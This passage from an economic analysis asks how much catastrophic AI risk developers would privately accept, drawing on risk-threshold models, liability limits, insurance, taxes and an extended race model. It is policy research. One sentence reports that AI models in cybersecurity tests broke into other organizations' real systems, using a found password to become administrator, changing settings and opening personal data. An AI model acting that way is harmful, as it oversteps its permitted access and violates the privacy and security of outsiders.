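When θ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is not worth a 10 percent risk, but a doubled lifespan is worth a risk of more than 25 percent. Wealth can improve a person's life only up to a limit, which does not apply to extra years of life. The person is also risking years of life, so the gain and the possible loss are easy to compare.

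Jones wrote the model for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, but it also describes one selfish person who discounts the future by 1 percent a year. In his simplest model, the size of the population cancels out because each person shares equally in the growth and the danger, as the ship's passengers do. His results therefore show what an ordinary person would accept and how far that depends on θ, but they don't apply to a founder with disproportionately large gains.

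Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get far more extreme answers. They assume AI could make the economy grow by 30 percent a year and people discount the future at 3 percent. Under these assumptions, a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth accepting when θ is 1, but the limit is about 1 in 100,000 when θ is 2. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

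With θ at 2 in both cases, Jones arrives at a threshold of 5 percent and Growiec and Prettner at 1 in 100,000. Their different growth rates explain little of this gap. How good life already is in each model matters more. In Jones's model, the average American consumes seven times as much as would make life barely worth living, which leaves some room for improvement below the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a starting point about 47,000 times that level, which leaves almost none. A low threshold therefore requires both a high θ and people who are already near the top of what wealth can do for them, as a founder probably is and a poor farmer is not.

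Growiec and Prettner also doubt that an average person's θ is the right one to use, because a few people, such as the heads of the leading AI companies, may make the decision for everyone. Their past business successes suggest that they are less averse to risk than most people. If so, the column for θ = 1 may describe them better than we would expect from their wealth alone.

### What selfish people would pay for safety

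A person may accept some risk of extinction and still want to spend heavily on reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, takes AI as given and asks what share of income a society should spend on making extinction less likely.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. How much of this is worth spending depends on what the money achieves.

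In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of the risk. On these assumptions, people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 percent of national income each year for the decade.

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, he also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best amount to spend averaged just over 8 percent, the figure the Australian Treasury lecture reports, and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, generally because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

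In the model, each person gives up some consumption and gets the protection that everyone's payments buy together. The results therefore don't show that selfishness is enough to make a developer careful. A developer that paid for the same protection alone would bear the whole cost, while its leaders would gain only the value of their own lives.

Suppose a safety program would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The program is worth about $17 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States if each life is valued at $10 million. It is worth $500,000 to ten directors who value their own lives at the same rate. Very rich people would pay more to stay alive, but even if each director's life were worth $10 billion to them, the program would be worth only $500 million to all ten. They would reject it at a price of $1 billion, even though the country should be willing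 to pay thousands of times that.

This is Grace's argument applied to spending, where it holds even if the directors don't have an unusual amount to gain. Jones writes of "huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs" and suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A government that was the sole developer would be closer to the society in his model, since it could tax the people it protected, but it would still have little selfish reason to give weight to foreigners' lives.

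### People who will die anyway

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, has since argued that people alive today may have good reason to accept a very high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

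He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching it increases a person's expected lifespan if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. In terms of the private threshold, L is 40 years and G is 1,360. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

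The 97 percent figure gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this year. Discounting later years by 3 percent a year would lower it to about 44 percent. Many people also value their next decade more than a decade they would live through after age 1,200. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although the simple formula values that gamble the same as the lifespan they already expect.

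The calculation also assumes that people must launch now or never, whereas a sole developer can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. But people die while they wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate with it, and r is the speed at which safety work shrinks the risk. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula then gives different answers for people of different ages:

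| Years left without AI | Highest risk accepted if the choice is now or never | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 13% |
| 40 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99% | 48% |

If the risk began at 50 percent, a developer with no competitors and 40 years left to live would want to wait about nine years before launching, and one with 10 years left would want to wait about four months. An elderly founder could therefore have a selfish reason to launch at nearly even odds of killing everyone, even without competitors, because the founder loses something by waiting, unlike the lone team in the 2013 model.

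Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for discounting, safety tests and faster progress on safety once the finished system is available to study. In these models, the best policy is often to pause for some months or a few years just before deployment. The old, the sick and the poor should still generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom also notes, without modeling it, that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profit and glory.

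A sole developer could also move too slowly. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may prefer to wait, and the launch may never happen. Their caution would harm the patients who died in the meantime. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay, and he worries more about it with a single dominant developer.

Grace describes someone who gains at other people's expense, whereas Bostrom assumes that everyone would share the longer lives. If he is right, a selfish leader's threshold could be very high and still be close to what the average living person should want.

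In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström denies that living people want to risk an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people how much risk they would accept, most would think the question was mad rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He believes that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom does not mention consent.

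Häggström has no survey to support his guess, and people often refuse to put a price on risks that they take every day. But his point about consent doesn't depend on the guess. Unlike a heart patient, who chooses surgery for himself, a developer that launched superintelligence would be choosing the risk for eight billion people, many of whom had decades of good health ahead of them.

People may also care about more than their own lifespan. Commenters on a version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they do, and said he would not defend the paper's standpoint as the correct one overall. He thought it worth working out what follows from one moral outlook at a time.

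### People who are not yet born

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose the most from extinction if their lives count. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, calls human extinction the ultimate market failure because future people cannot buy insurance against our mistakes or pay us to protect them. No market shows how much they value survival, so their interests count only as far as living people choose to care about them.

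Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists has lost anything. On what the lecture calls a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but cannot harm people who would otherwise have been born later. On the total view, the wellbeing those people would have had is part of the loss. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value.

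Counting future people can make a planner either more or less cautious, since they could enjoy the benefits of AI as well as suffer from its failure. Jones tests this by giving the future more weight. With infinite consumption and θ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because so many future people would benefit from living longer.

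The 91 percent figure assumes a choice between taking the risk now and never having the technology. A sole developer could usually also build it later and more safely, and living and future people have different interests in whether to wait. If ten years of work would eliminate the risk, then on Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, a person with 40 years left has a 22 percent chance of dying during the wait and would accept a risk of up to 21 percent to avoid waiting. A person born in 2100 would get the technology either way. Launching ten years early offers them practically nothing and might prevent them from ever existing, so a planner acting on their behalf would accept almost no risk.

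The conflict over delay is the best argument that extinction mostly harms other people. It can arise even if a founder is not greedy or unusually willing to take risks. Leaders who sincerely wanted what was best for everyone alive, including themselves, could still launch too early from the standpoint of future generations.

How much too early depends on how many future people the planner counts and how heavily it discounts their lives. Leigh points out that a 5 percent discount rate would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of everyone now alive. Future generations would hardly affect the planner's decision at that rate, but they would dominate it at a rate near zero.

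Putting a government in charge might not help them much. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived, and relatively little to living people in other countries. A critic replied that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and expect to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Both may be right, since a government can care somewhat about future people and still spend far more on present ones.

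### When the wish to live is enough

People who think the prospect of dying with everyone else restrains a developer have a good reply to Grace, which is that deterrence can work even when the shares are far from equal. When θ is 2, the founder in the table would stop at 0.14 percent, far below the citizens' threshold of 7.7 percent.

This reply works for leaders who are rich, expect to gain little from success except money, and are close to the point where more money stops mattering. In the calculation for fame, a prize worth a seventh of what life already offers was enough to raise the threshold to almost 13 percent.

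The prospect of a longer life weakens the reply much more. If success would double the founder's remaining years from 40 to 80, the threshold would rise from 0.14 percent to about 50 percent, assuming future years are not discounted. A strong wish to live is then a reason both to wait and to go ahead, since the person who most fears death also has the most to gain from a cure for aging. It favors caution only if the founder is in a position to wait for a safer system, expects the cure to come from somewhere else, or doubts that AI will provide one.

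The catastrophe must also come soon enough to kill the people responsible if they are to bear any of the loss. Grace notes that in many scenarios it would take decades. A founder with 25 years left to live loses nothing personally from an extinction 30 years away, so L is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. Growiec and Prettner find that delay can make extinction acceptable even for society as a whole. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and θ at 1, they calculate that the growth would justify certain extinction 42 years after AI takes over. With θ at 2, extinction would have to be 379 years away.

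Concern for others can narrow the gap. If a founder values humanity's survival at H, apart from their own life, the threshold becomes G/(G + L + H). The reckless founder in the table has θ at 1 and a threshold of 39 percent. If this founder cared ten times as much about humanity's survival as about their own, the threshold would fall to just under 6 percent. That is lower than the citizen's 10 percent, but still far above what a planner who gave full weight to future generations might allow.

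A low threshold also restrains only leaders who believe the actual risk exceeds it, and some leaders doubt the risk is real. A founder whose limit is 0.14 percent could honestly estimate the risk at 0.1 percent and go ahead. Telling 0.1 percent from 1 percent would be very hard for a technology nobody has used before, and the founder would be judging a project on which they had staked their career.

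## The view that a sole developer neglects catastrophes that fall on outsiders

A founder who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still believe that it could ruin a country. If that country is far away, the founder's life is not at stake, and the founder can lose mostly money, reputation and power. People who expect a sole developer to neglect such disasters argue that there is a limit to what it can lose, however large the harm and whether or not it has rivals.

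Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, observe that those who cause AI's social harms generally do not suffer them. Their main examples are small, such as households that pay higher electricity bills because of a nearby data center, but they also list catastrophic risk. Liability law is meant to correct this by making whoever causes harm pay for it, but it works less well as the harm grows.

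### A developer can lose only what it owns

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard explanation. A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Someone with $30,000 loses all of it whether they do $30,000 or $100,000 of damage, so they have no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on running it safely.

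In Shavell's model, a company takes precautions that cost it x, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm ℓ. The best level of precaution for society is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)ℓ

Suppose that the company must pay for any harm it causes, but owns only y, which is less than ℓ. If it cares only about its average result, it minimizes

x + p(x)y

A company takes the same care whether an accident would cost slightly more than it owns or a thousand times more, because it would lose everything it owns in either case.

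Suppose a sole developer is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Even if every victim sues and wins, the developer bears 1 percent of the loss. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 10 percent without precautions, and that each $1 billion spent on safety halves it.

| | Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
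|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 | 10% | $10 trillion |
| Developer's choice | $6.1 billion | 0.14% | $144 billion |
| Planner's choice | $12.8 billion | 0.0014% | $1.4 billion |

The developer spends nearly half as much as the planner would, but leaves a hundred times the risk. It saves less than $7 billion, while the rest of the world bears over $140 billion more in expected harm. Observers might easily miss this, because a company that spends $6 billion on safety looks responsible, and its spending is responsible if you count only the trillion dollars it has at stake.

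Shavell also shows that a company with few enough assets takes no care at all. In this example, that would happen below about $14 billion in assets.

These results assume strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper precautions pays nothing, which gives it a stronger incentive to take them. This incentive can work even on companies that own less than the harm they might do. In the example, a developer would take full care under strict liability only if it owned $100 trillion, but about $37 trillion would be enough under negligence. A developer worth $1 trillion would still choose to be careless, because full care would cost it $12.8 billion and carelessness about $7.6 billion, including the chance of losing the company. A negligence rule also needs courts that can tell what proper care is, and AI developers themselves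 disagree about that.

A valuation of $1 trillion is realistic. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* named Anthropic as one of three American companies that might go public that year at more than $1 trillion.

### Untraceable harm, foreign victims and immune states

A 1 percent loss share is the most that liability could achieve in this example, and several things can reduce it.

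Victims may not be able to prove who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had often treated injurers who escape identification and injurers who cannot pay as the same problem. Courts could in principle correct for the chance of escape by raising damages, for instance doubling them if half of all injurers escape identification. But doubling damages has no effect on a developer that already loses everything when caught.

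AI may make the cause of an injury unusually hard to prove. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Without a disclosure, the system's owner might notice the intrusion but never learn which company's AI was responsible.

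Foreign victims face other obstacles. American courts can decline to hear a case that would be better heard in another country, as a New York court did in 1986 with the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster in India. The victims must then win at home and find a way to collect from a company whose assets are abroad.

A government developer might owe no damages. The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits against the federal government but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims over policy decisions that the law leaves to officials' discretion.

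Suppose again that the developer would gain $100 billion if its project succeeded, and that it fears only legal claims. The planner's threshold is about 1 percent in every row.

| Legal position | Developer's expected loss if disaster strikes | Loss share | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim can sue and prove the cause | $1 trillion | 1% | 9% |
| Victims can prove the cause half the time | $500 billion | 0.5% | 17% |
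| Only 0.2% of the harm falls on people who can sue | $200 billion | 0.2% | 33% |
| Only 0.2% can sue, and they can prove the cause half the time | $100 billion | 0.1% | 50% |
| The developer is a state with full immunity | $0 | 0% | 100% |

Any difficulty of proof reduces the developer's expected loss, but excluding foreign victims reduces it only if the claims that reach a court total less than the developer owns. If 80 percent of the harm fell on people who could not sue, the remaining $20 trillion in claims would still bankrupt the developer. In this example, its loss would shrink only if those claims covered less than 1 percent of the harm, which is unlikely in a worldwide disaster but quite possible in one confined to a distant region.

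The last row overstates what a state would accept at home. A government that collects a quarter of national income in tax loses about a quarter of any income destroyed within its borders, compared with the company's 1 percent, and its leaders may also lose office. A state developer would therefore have more reason than a company to avoid a disaster at home, but possibly less reason to avoid one abroad.

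### Lawmakers, developers and insurers

Lawmakers have proposed both more and less liability for AI. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm the systems cause. Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about those systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their injury. A separate European directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software.

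Whichever approach prevails, liability law cannot make a company pay more than it has. So legislation on proof and fault could move a developer between rows of the table, but not above the top row.

Some developers have preferred liability to rules that apply in advance. When California was debating Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that would come before any harm, and instead hold companies responsible for catastrophes caused by inadequate precautions. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about the right precautions to write them into law. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that such rules should be federal, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's argument was reasonable at the time, but liability depends on the threat of having to pay afterwards, which is weakest for the largest disasters. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development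 (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic was asking for mandatory checks on AI by November 2026. Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary.

Insurance could in theory make up for what liability lacks. An insurer that covered the full $100 trillion would charge for the full risk, including harm beyond the developer's own assets. At a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster, a fair premium would be $100 billion a year. But a developer worth $1 trillion would not buy such a policy willingly, because $99 billion of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people. Shavell finds that a company that isn't risk-averse buys no cover when the harm exceeds its assets.

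Insurers are not eager to sell it either. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion removes the premium, which was the one part of the system that could have made the developer pay for harm beyond what it owns. It doesn't reduce the developer's own loss, and may even make the developer more careful, since the developer must now pay for ordinary accidents itself.

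### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described these limits in October 2026 in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic also told investors that its current policies might not provide enough cover, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig).

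Companies list even unlikely dangers in these documents, partly so that investors cannot later complain that nobody warned them. The warning about insurance is still informative, because Anthropic has had to buy insurance.

Victims of a disaster might collect much less from Anthropic than its valuation suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's funds at $131 billion, about 13 percent of a $1 trillion valuation, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Most of the valuation reflects expected future profit. If a disaster ended that expectation, shareholders would lose that value, but victims would not receive it. Shareholders' fear of such a loss can still deter the company, even though it may have very little left to compensate victims.

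*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover certain losses of other parties without any cap, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement came to little more than 1 percent of the company's funds. Copyright claims like these are well suited to the courts, because the authors knew which company had copied their books and could prove what they owned. Even without a cap, Anthropic can pay no more than the company is worth, and it has made no such promise to strangers on another continent.

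Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because an S-1 is written for investors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic did tell investors that a severe incident could harm the public, and it listed the consequences for itself as liability, regulatory costs and lost customer trust. Outsiders' losses become the company's own through these consequences, and investors have no financial reason to care about any other losses to outsiders.

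### What happened to claims against Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy is a very small example of what can happen when an AI company shrinks before everyone with a claim against it has collected. The company ran a service where people talked with invented characters, and families sued it over the deaths of underage users. It confirmed in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

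Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license its technology. By the time of its bankruptcy, the company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of the assets, and in November the court approved rules for an auction in which others could outbid it.

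The families did not have to rely on the bankruptcy, because they had also sued Google, a far richer company. Character.AI and Google had agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the lawsuits on undisclosed terms. A sole developer's victims might have no such company to sue.

People with other claims have to wait for the sale. The proceeds generally go first to secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and ordinary claimants, including people with unresolved lawsuits, share what is left. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general had told the court that any sale must deal with the company's "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They were trying to protect users from future harm, not to secure payment for harm already done.

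The Character.AI case shows how far a company's assets can fall in two years. It doesn't prove that lawsuits ruined the company, or that it took risks because it expected to go bankrupt. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. A founder who expects to sell the company, or to pay its profits out to shareholders, before a disaster has even less to lose than Shavell's model implies.

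### Making the developer pay in advance

Shavell discusses several ways to make up for a company's lack of assets, including requiring insurance. This works well if insurers can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, it can backfire, because a fully insured company no longer has its own assets at risk, and in Shavell's model it then takes no care. A developer's precautions include judgments about when to trust a test or halt a training run, which an insurer would find harder to check than a sprinkler system.

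In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is more hopeful. He argues that lawmakers should require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they jointly own. Such an insurer would have the expertise to monitor the developers and a reason to fund safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea, though he admits that insurers often fail to make their customers safer.

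Trout's proposal seems to need more than one developer. When several companies own an insurer, each has a reason to object if another is careless, since all of them would pay. A sole developer would own the entire insurer that was supposed to discipline it. Trout would forbid this arrangement, known as a pure captive. An independent insurer could replace it, but would have only one customer, and one disaster could bankrupt it.

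A minimum asset requirement would exclude companies too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can also keep out companies whose activities are worthwhile. A requirement high enough to cover a $100 trillion disaster would exclude every company.

Lawmakers could also extend liability to investors and suppliers. If the developer's backers had $9 trillion between them and the law could reach all of it, $10 trillion would be at stake instead of $1 trillion. The backers would then have good reason to monitor the developer, but many of them would probably refuse to invest.

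A tax avoids the problem of collecting after a disaster. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes can make companies pay for the harm they impose, and Jones's proposed tax on AI chips has a similar purpose. A company that could never pay for the actual harm may still be able to pay for the expected harm. At a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, the charge for a $100 trillion disaster would be $10 billion. At 1 percent it would be $1 trillion, which would close the company, but the planner would also want it closed at that level of risk.

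Someone would have to estimate the risk to set the tax, and a tenfold error in the estimate would change the tax tenfold. A flat tax also does nothing for safety once the developer has decided to go ahead. To encourage precautions, the tax must fall when the developer takes them, so the tax office, like an insurer, would have to judge how careful the developer was.

That leaves safety regulation and criminal law. Shavell notes that regulation is limited by what the regulator knows, but it takes effect before the harm and does not depend on what the company owns. Under criminal law, directors could face prison, which is one of the few penalties they could still fear if the company were bankrupt.

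### Leaders who expect to survive

A disaster worse than a regional one but short of extinction could kill most people and spare those who have prepared for it. A leader with a well-stocked refuge might see a pandemic that kills 90 percent of humanity as a danger only to others.

Some technology executives have made such preparations. Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He said in 2023 that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. He may well be right about an AI that was trying to kill everyone, but a refuge could help against an engineered virus or a long failure of the power grid.

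Expecting to survive a catastrophe could greatly raise a founder's private threshold. For a rich founder who expected success to bring lasting fame, the threshold was almost 13 percent if catastrophe meant certain death. It would rise to about 59 percent if the founder expected a 90 percent chance of surviving in comfort. This is probably too high, because life after such a disaster would be unpleasant even for the rich. If survivors had only half their former wellbeing, the threshold would be about 21 percent.

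A refuge that would fail changes the founder's decision just as much as one that would work, as long as the founder trusts it. It also matters who else is inside. A founder whose friends, children and colleagues would all die would lose most of what makes survival worth having, and a company cannot easily keep thousands of employees loyal to a project that only its directors expect to survive.

### Disasters that leave the developer stronger

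The calculations so far assume that a disaster harms the developer, but some disasters could benefit it. If an attack by rogue AI systems disabled a region's banks and communications, the region might depend on the developer to rebuild them, on whatever terms it offered. A state that developed AI might gain if a disaster crippled an enemy.

Suppose the developer would gain $100 billion from success and $50 billion from the disaster. It would profit either way, so no probability of disaster would make it stop. Avoiding the disaster would be worth only $50 billion to it. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each $1 billion spent on safety, the developer would spend about $1.8 billion and accept a risk of almost 3 percent, about two thousand times what the planner would accept. If it gained more from the disaster than from success, it would spend nothing on safety.

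The developer might assign fewer people to preventing a disaster that would hurt outsiders than to preventing accidents that would hurt the company. This could happen without anyone wanting or planning the disaster, or deciding that outsiders matter less.

Milder versions of this conflict already exist. Faivre and Cen list workers who lose their jobs to AI among the people it harms. The developer profits from the sale that puts a worker out of a job, and the worker usually has no legal claim because the law doesn't normally treat competition as an injury. Customers may gain more than workers lose, so a planner would not necessarily want to prevent the losses. But if the job losses were large and sudden enough to count as a catastrophe, the developer's profits would be highest when it most needed a reason to slow down.

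The problem is worse if a catastrophe gives the developer political power. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that widely used AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", according to Nolan. Liability, taxes and criminal law work only if the government is stronger than the developer. If a disaster left the developer in control of the courts, or left the government unable to function without the developer's systems, none of these would be a credible threat. Making the developer bear a larger share of the losses could not fix this, because it would no longer be losing anything. A remedy would have to prevent the transfer of power, for example by keeping some of the systems a country relies on out of the developer's hands.

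### Customers, voters and governments

Besides facing lawsuits, a company that harms people loses customers, angers the public and prompts governments to intervene. A chief executive might fear all three more than a trial that could take ten years.

Lost sales and seizure matter most where the law is weak. If only 0.2 percent of the victims could sue, the developer would lose $200 billion in court, but an exodus of customers could wipe out the other $800 billion of its value and bring its threshold back from 33 percent to 9 percent. Where the law already works, these punishments add little, because the owners can lose the company's value only once, whether to lawsuits, lost sales or seizure. Even if every punishment applied in full, the developer would bear $1 trillion of a $100 trillion loss.

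Customers also can't be relied on to protect strangers. Trout argues that market forces discipline companies fairly well when their products injure customers, but much less well when they injure other people. A hospital would stop using an AI system that gave its patients the wrong drugs, but it would have less reason to stop if the same company's research model disabled ports on another continent, though its managers might be appalled.

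Having no rival may weaken this protection further. Suppose a customer pays the developer $100 for a service they value at $150, and a rival offers one they value at $140 for the same price. After a disaster, the customer would give up $15 to avoid dealing with the developer. The developer's service is now worth $35 more to them than it costs, compared with $40 for the rival's, so they switch. Without a rival, their only alternative is no AI at all, so they stay.

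However, a sole developer might use its position to raise prices. At $145, the customer gains only $5 from the service and would rather do without it than put up with the developer. So a monopolist that had taken most of the benefit from its customers might lose many of them after a disaster, whereas one that had kept prices low or become indispensable would keep them.

Public anger could restrain a sole developer more than it would any one of several developers. Trout notes that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, and that each company bears only part of that damage. A sole developer would bear all of it. It also could not easily claim that somebody else's system was responsible, which would help victims in court as well.

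Governments can hurt AI companies. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the S-1.

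But the dispute began over Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not over harm to outsiders. A developer that watched the case might conclude that it could avoid punishment by pleasing the government. The government could also turn to other suppliers. If there were only one developer, the government would not have that option and might rescue the developer even after it had caused a disaster. Trout warns that companies take less care when they expect a bailout.

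Government seizure is the threat most likely to influence a founder who cares more about power than money. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, a special class of share keeps the founders largely in control of the company indefinitely. Nationalization would end that control, and insurance could not restore it. A government would be able to take over a sole developer and would have a motive to do so, but mainly in response to harm to its own citizens or a threat to its authority.

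Victims abroad would have to depend on their own governments. A large country could close its market to the developer, seize the developer's local data centers or threaten the state that protected it, and a nuclear power could threaten much worse. These penalties could exceed the value of the company, so they might restrain a developer that no court could reach. A small, poor country would have few ways to retaliate, so its people would be among the easiest for a sole developer to put at risk.

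## The race model with two kinds of catastrophe

The 2013 race model assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. That assumption fits extinction, but a developer whose AI disabled a distant region might keep most of what it had won. If the winner can keep part of the prize after a disaster, racing becomes more dangerous, and how safe a lone developer is depends on how much it would keep.

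*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) notes that the model can also describe disasters from which society recovers, but only if they hurt all the firms equally, as might happen if governments responded by banning the technology.

Newer models mostly keep the assumption that a catastrophe harms every competitor. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that losing control of a superintelligence would ruin both states in their model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) counts the sudden loss of most jobs as a possible catastrophe but still assumes that it would harm every competitor, even though the company selling the AI might profit.

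### A winner that keeps part of the prize

This report extends Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model by changing one payoff. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, the winner keeps a fraction k of the prize, and everyone else still gets 0.

k measures what the developer would have left after a disaster, not how many people would die. When k is 0, the model is the same as the original, which fits extinction. When k is close to 1, the developer loses almost nothing. A disaster that most people survived could still have a k of 0 if lawsuits took everything the developer owned.

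As before, take the case in which no team knows any team's capability. A winner with safety level s now expects s + (1 − s)k, while a team that loses to an equally safe rival expects s(1 − e). Winning instead of losing is therefore worth

se + (1 − s)k

Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε turns a narrow defeat into a victory with probability ε/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, and a disaster now costs the winner only 1 − k. Teams stop cutting when

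[se + (1 − s)k]/μ = (1 − k)/n

which gives

s = [μ(1 − k)/n − k] / (e − k)

The formula holds for two or more teams when k is less than e. The teams take no precautions if the result is below 0 and choose total safety if it is above 1. When k is 0, the formula reduces to the original μ/(en).

If μ and e are both 1 and the winner keeps a fifth of the prize after a disaster, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent for two teams and from 80 to 100 percent for five.

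The risk increases for two reasons. First, the winner has less to lose. If every team, not only the winner, kept a fifth of the prize after a disaster, the risk for two teams would rise from 50 to 60 percent. The other 15 points come from the second reason, which is that only the team that causes the disaster keeps anything afterwards. A team that expects its rival to be reckless therefore has a reason to win even a race that is likely to end badly.

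Teams abandon all precautions once k reaches μ/(μ + n). With μ at 1, that threshold is a third of the prize for two teams and a sixth for five. A race that was safe in the original model can also become dangerous. With μ at 3 and e at 1, two teams would choose total safety if a disaster destroyed the whole prize, but they would accept a 50 percent risk of disaster if the winner still kept half the prize.

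When k is greater than e, the teams may settle on either of two outcomes. With two fairly friendly teams (e at 0.2, k at 0.5 and μ at 1), neither gains by cutting safety if each expects the other to be perfectly safe. If each expects the other to take no precautions, both will take none, because a careful team would probably lose the race and be left with nothing after the disaster.

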